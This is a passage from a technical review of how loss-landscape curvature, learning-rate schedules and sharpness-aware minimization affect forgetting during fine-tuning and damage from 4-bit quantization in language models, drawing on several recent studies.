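Model A is five times sharper, but it still forgets less than a quarter as much as B if fine-tuning moves the weights mainly in the second direction. Rounding that moves the weights equally in both directions raises A's loss four times as much as B's. Rounding resembles random noise, so the Hessian trace is a reasonable guide to its effect. Fine-tuning follows the gradients of a new task, so its effect depends on whether those gradients overlap with the steep directions of the old loss.

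A developer usually can't know Δ during pretraining, and Δ may be too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate. Some methods therefore apply the formula later, during fine-tuning. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to preserve the dominant singular directions of the pretrained weight matrices, because these overlap strongly with the steep directions of the Fisher matrix and take much less computation to find than the steep directions themselves.

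### Longer pretraining can mean more forgetting

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies saved during the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning on instructions, the copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in OLMo-7B, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

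These copies came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained on more text and at lower learning rates. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Beyond a certain amount of training, the extra damage outweighed the improvement from further training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. When they chose the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining still increased forgetting on several tasks.

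They also give a simple theory based on a linear network with two d × d weight matrices. The network learns the components of its target one at a time, from largest to smallest. Learning a component of size σ lowers the loss by σ², but adding noise of variance γ² to every weight then raises the loss by about 2dγ²σ more than it would have without that component. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a component of size 2 lowers the loss by 4 and the noise adds back 1, so the loss is still lower overall. Learning a component of size 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01 and the noise adds 0.05, so the loss ends up higher. Learning more components makes the network more fragile, even if the learning rate doesn't change.

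### The effect of lowering the learning rate

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that sharpness rises because the learning rate falls, rather than because the model trains on more text. At the edge of stability, sharpness stays near 2/η, so lowering the learning rate η allows it to rise. They estimated sharpness in five language models by adding a little noise to every weight and measuring how much the predictions changed. In a model with 14 million weights, where they could compute the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the estimate closely followed that eigenvalue.

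Two of the five models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, kept their learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat and then rose steeply as the learning rate fell. Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of SmolLM3 from different points in pretraining, and found that forgetting increased sharply at the same stage as sharpness.

The learning rate used for fine-tuning has the opposite effect. Across four models with about 1 billion weights, higher fine-tuning rates caused more forgetting even when the models reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. The reason is that the model's internal features shift roughly in proportion to the step size, while larger steps bring diminishing returns in the loss. To second order, the shift per unit of progress is proportional to

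1/(1 − ηc/2)

where c is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss along the step. This factor is 1.1 when ηc is 0.2 and 2 when ηc is 1. Doubling the curvature has the same effect on it as doubling the learning rate. In the experiments, starting from a later, sharper copy did indeed look much like raising the fine-tuning rate.

Rofin and colleagues also tested directly whether lowering the learning rate raises sharpness, but the result contradicted their prediction. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay to zero over the last 1,000 steps. The estimated sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suggest that the run was too short, or that switching to different training text disturbed it. The test was weak because the decay covered only about 2 billion tokens, versus about 1 trillion in the original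 training. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't establish causation.

Training models from scratch with different schedules gives better evidence. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and started the decay at several points. Sharpness, the Hessian trace and the damage from rounding the weights to 4 bits all rose whenever the learning rate fell. The rounding damage ended at a similar level whether the model had seen about 10 billion tokens or 100 billion. Public models with up to 32 billion weights showed the same jump in rounding damage during decay.

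Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models without any learning rate decay. This made the Hessian trace of a model with 1 billion weights two to three times lower. Its pretraining loss was 0.071 higher than with the best decaying schedule, but its average score after fine-tuning was 0.3 points higher. For a model with 8 billion weights, the pretraining loss was 0.127 higher and the fine-tuned score was 1.1 points higher.

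These experiments make it likely that learning-rate decay raises curvature, but the amount of text may matter too. The controlled runs of Springer and colleagues all ended at a learning rate of zero, yet the models still became more fragile with more text. The shape of the schedule may explain part of this. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that rounding damage also grew with the number of tokens under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training. With a constant rate and a late decay, the damage stopped growing in the model with 160 million weights but still grew slowly in one with 70 million.

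### Measuring curvature with forward passes

Most measurements of the Hessian need Hessian-vector products, which some fast software for training language models doesn't support. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called critical sharpness, which needs only forward passes, where the model computes its loss without computing gradients. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, where the critical learning rate η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss.

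To find η_c, they double or halve a first guess until the loss changes from falling to rising, or the reverse. They then repeatedly halve the interval between the last two guesses. Because the previous answer is usually a good first guess, the search takes only five or six forward passes.

For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, the critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared component of the gradient along each eigenvector. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and the gradient's components along their eigenvectors are 1 and 3, the critical sharpness is (1 × 100 + 9 × 1)/10 = 10.9. It can't exceed the largest eigenvalue, and equals it only when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. For optimisers such as Adam, a similar result holds approximately for a Hessian rescaled by the optimiser's step sizes.

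The two measures can therefore behave differently. In a small image classifier trained with full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue rose steadily from early in training, while critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped to 2/η. In a transformer with about 100 million weights, however, both measures fell as the learning rate rose at the start of training, stayed level while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate fell.

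Kalra and colleagues then measured saved copies of OLMo-2 7B. After an initial drop, critical sharpness rose throughout pretraining on 4 trillion tokens and throughout mid-training, a shorter stage on 50 billion tokens of selected data. They had to use batches about 60 times smaller than the originals and reconstruct the optimiser's internal state, so the trend is more reliable than the exact values. The learning rate was falling for almost the whole period, so this result doesn't show how much of the rise came from the falling learning rate and how much from training on more text.

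### Choosing the mix of old and new data

The same search can compute the update from one loss and measure its effect on another. Kalra and colleagues call the result relative critical sharpness. In their main application, they compute the update u from a mixture of mathematics and ordinary web text, then look for the smallest learning rate at which applying u raises the loss on web text alone.

When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative critical sharpness for web text was about ten times as high as for the other evaluation tasks. Adding web text to the mixture lowered it, but adding too much raised the relative critical sharpness for mathematics and general knowledge. The values met when web text made up about 70% of the mixture, which should allow the largest learning rate that doesn't harm any of the tasks.

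To check this, they trained the model on 1 billion tokens with various mixtures and learning rates. Mathematics scores improved most with little web text and a high learning rate, but this reduced general knowledge. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the prediction. OLMo-2's developers used 47% web text in their full mid-training mixture. The measure predicts that about 60% would be the best compromise there too, but Kalra and colleagues haven't tested that prediction.

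The measure is useful, but it depends on more than curvature. If L₁ is the loss on web text and H₁ its Hessian, then to second order the relative critical sharpness is

uᵀH₁u / (u·∇L₁)

The denominator of relative critical sharpness measures gradient alignment. If the update becomes twice as well aligned with the gradient on web text, relative critical sharpness halves even though the curvature hasn't changed. If the update conflicts with that gradient, every step raises the loss on web text, however flat the surface is. Adding web text to the mixture improves the alignment directly, so the fall in relative critical sharpness doesn't show that the landscape became flatter.

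### Sharpness-aware pretraining

Watts and colleagues tested whether flatter pretrained models forget less after fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens. The optimizer was either AdamW, a standard version of Adam with weight decay, or SAM, which takes its gradient at a nearby point of higher loss. They then fine-tuned each model on five datasets with many learning rates, so that they could compare the rise in pretraining loss between models that had learned the new task equally well.

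SAM led to less forgetting across the model sizes and datasets. For the model with 60 million weights trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after training with AdamW but only 0.1 after training with SAM. The models trained with SAM had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss, but this doesn't seem to explain why they forgot less, because the advantage remained when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss.

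SAM also reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding. After 24 billion tokens of training, rounding raised the loss by 0.08 with SAM and by 0.14 with AdamW. In the longest training runs, the damage was two to three times smaller with SAM.

Two simpler changes had similar effects. Higher peak learning rates reduced both forgetting and damage from rounding, even at ten times the rate that gave the lowest pretraining loss. Lowering the learning rate over only the last 5% of training gave the least forgetting for a given amount of learning, while lowering it over the last 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss.

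The advantage of SAM grew with the amount of text, because the AdamW models became more fragile. This trend is harder to interpret than the comparison at a single budget, because Watts and colleagues tuned the peak learning rate for each budget. For the model with 60 million weights, it fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. They also found that a lower peak rate increases forgetting, so the extra text may not be the only cause.

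SAM roughly doubles the computation for each training step. Using it only in the last 10% of training, while the learning rate falls, kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation. Watts and colleagues used SAM this way for 50 billion tokens of mid-training on OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. Forgetting was 31% and 22% lower than with ordinary mid-training after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets, and 35% lower after fine-tuning on instructions. It was no lower after fine-tuning on a music dataset, although music had shown some of the clearest reductions in the smaller models.

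With 4-bit rounding, the loss in average benchmark score was 40% smaller, but most of this came from one test:

| Mid-training | Average of ten benchmarks | Average after rounding | Mathematical word problems | Word problems after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 43.2 | 38.9 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| SAM | 42.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |

After rounding, the SAM model leads by 13.6 points on the word problems but by only about 0.4 points on average across the other nine benchmarks. This is good evidence that SAM protected the model's ability to solve word problems, but weak evidence of a broad benefit at this scale.

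### Is curvature the cause?

All these changes to pretraining lower curvature and reduce later damage, but they also change what the model learns. SAM, for instance, can help small ReLU networks generalise in ways that low sharpness alone doesn't explain. Watts and colleagues therefore checked the quadratic formula directly on the 60-million-weight models, using the actual weight changes from fine-tuning on code.

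They found that SAM and higher peak learning rates reduced the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning. They conclude that the models forgot less because of this flattening, not because their weights moved a shorter distance. However, the direction of fine-tuning depends on the pretrained model, so the curvatures they compared were measured along different directions.

The formula also usually predicted more forgetting than occurred. It was accurate for small fine-tuning learning rates and models trained on little text, but overestimated forgetting most for AdamW models trained on a lot of text, which are also the most fragile. Curvature therefore gives a rough upper limit on forgetting, and reducing it doesn't necessarily reduce the actual forgetting. For example, if the formula predicts a rise in loss of 2 and the true rise is 0.5, halving the curvature could leave the true rise unchanged.

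Rounding a model's weights is a cleaner test than fine-tuning because it doesn't follow the gradients of a new task. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that rounding moved the weights further in models trained with higher learning rates, yet raised their loss less. A flatter loss surface can explain this result, which distance alone can't. Averaging the weights from several points in training also led to flatter minima and less damage from rounding, without learning-rate decay.

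The evidence is weaker for scores after fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues report a correlation of −0.709 between the Hessian trace and the fine-tuned score, but from only seven learning-rate schedules, too few for a correlation of this size to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

Watts and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, preference optimisation (training a model to favour the better of two answers) or adapters (small sets of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed). Each could change the direction or size of Δ, so a model that is flat in the directions used by ordinary fine-tuning might not be flat in the directions used by these methods. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a reason to expect differences. In its simplified classifier, ordinary fine-tuning causes forgetting by fitting the style of the examples as well as their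 meaning, whereas reinforcement learning with exact gradients avoids this when training starts without a preference for any style. So two methods could cause different amounts of forgetting even when they start from the same pretrained model, with the same Hessian.
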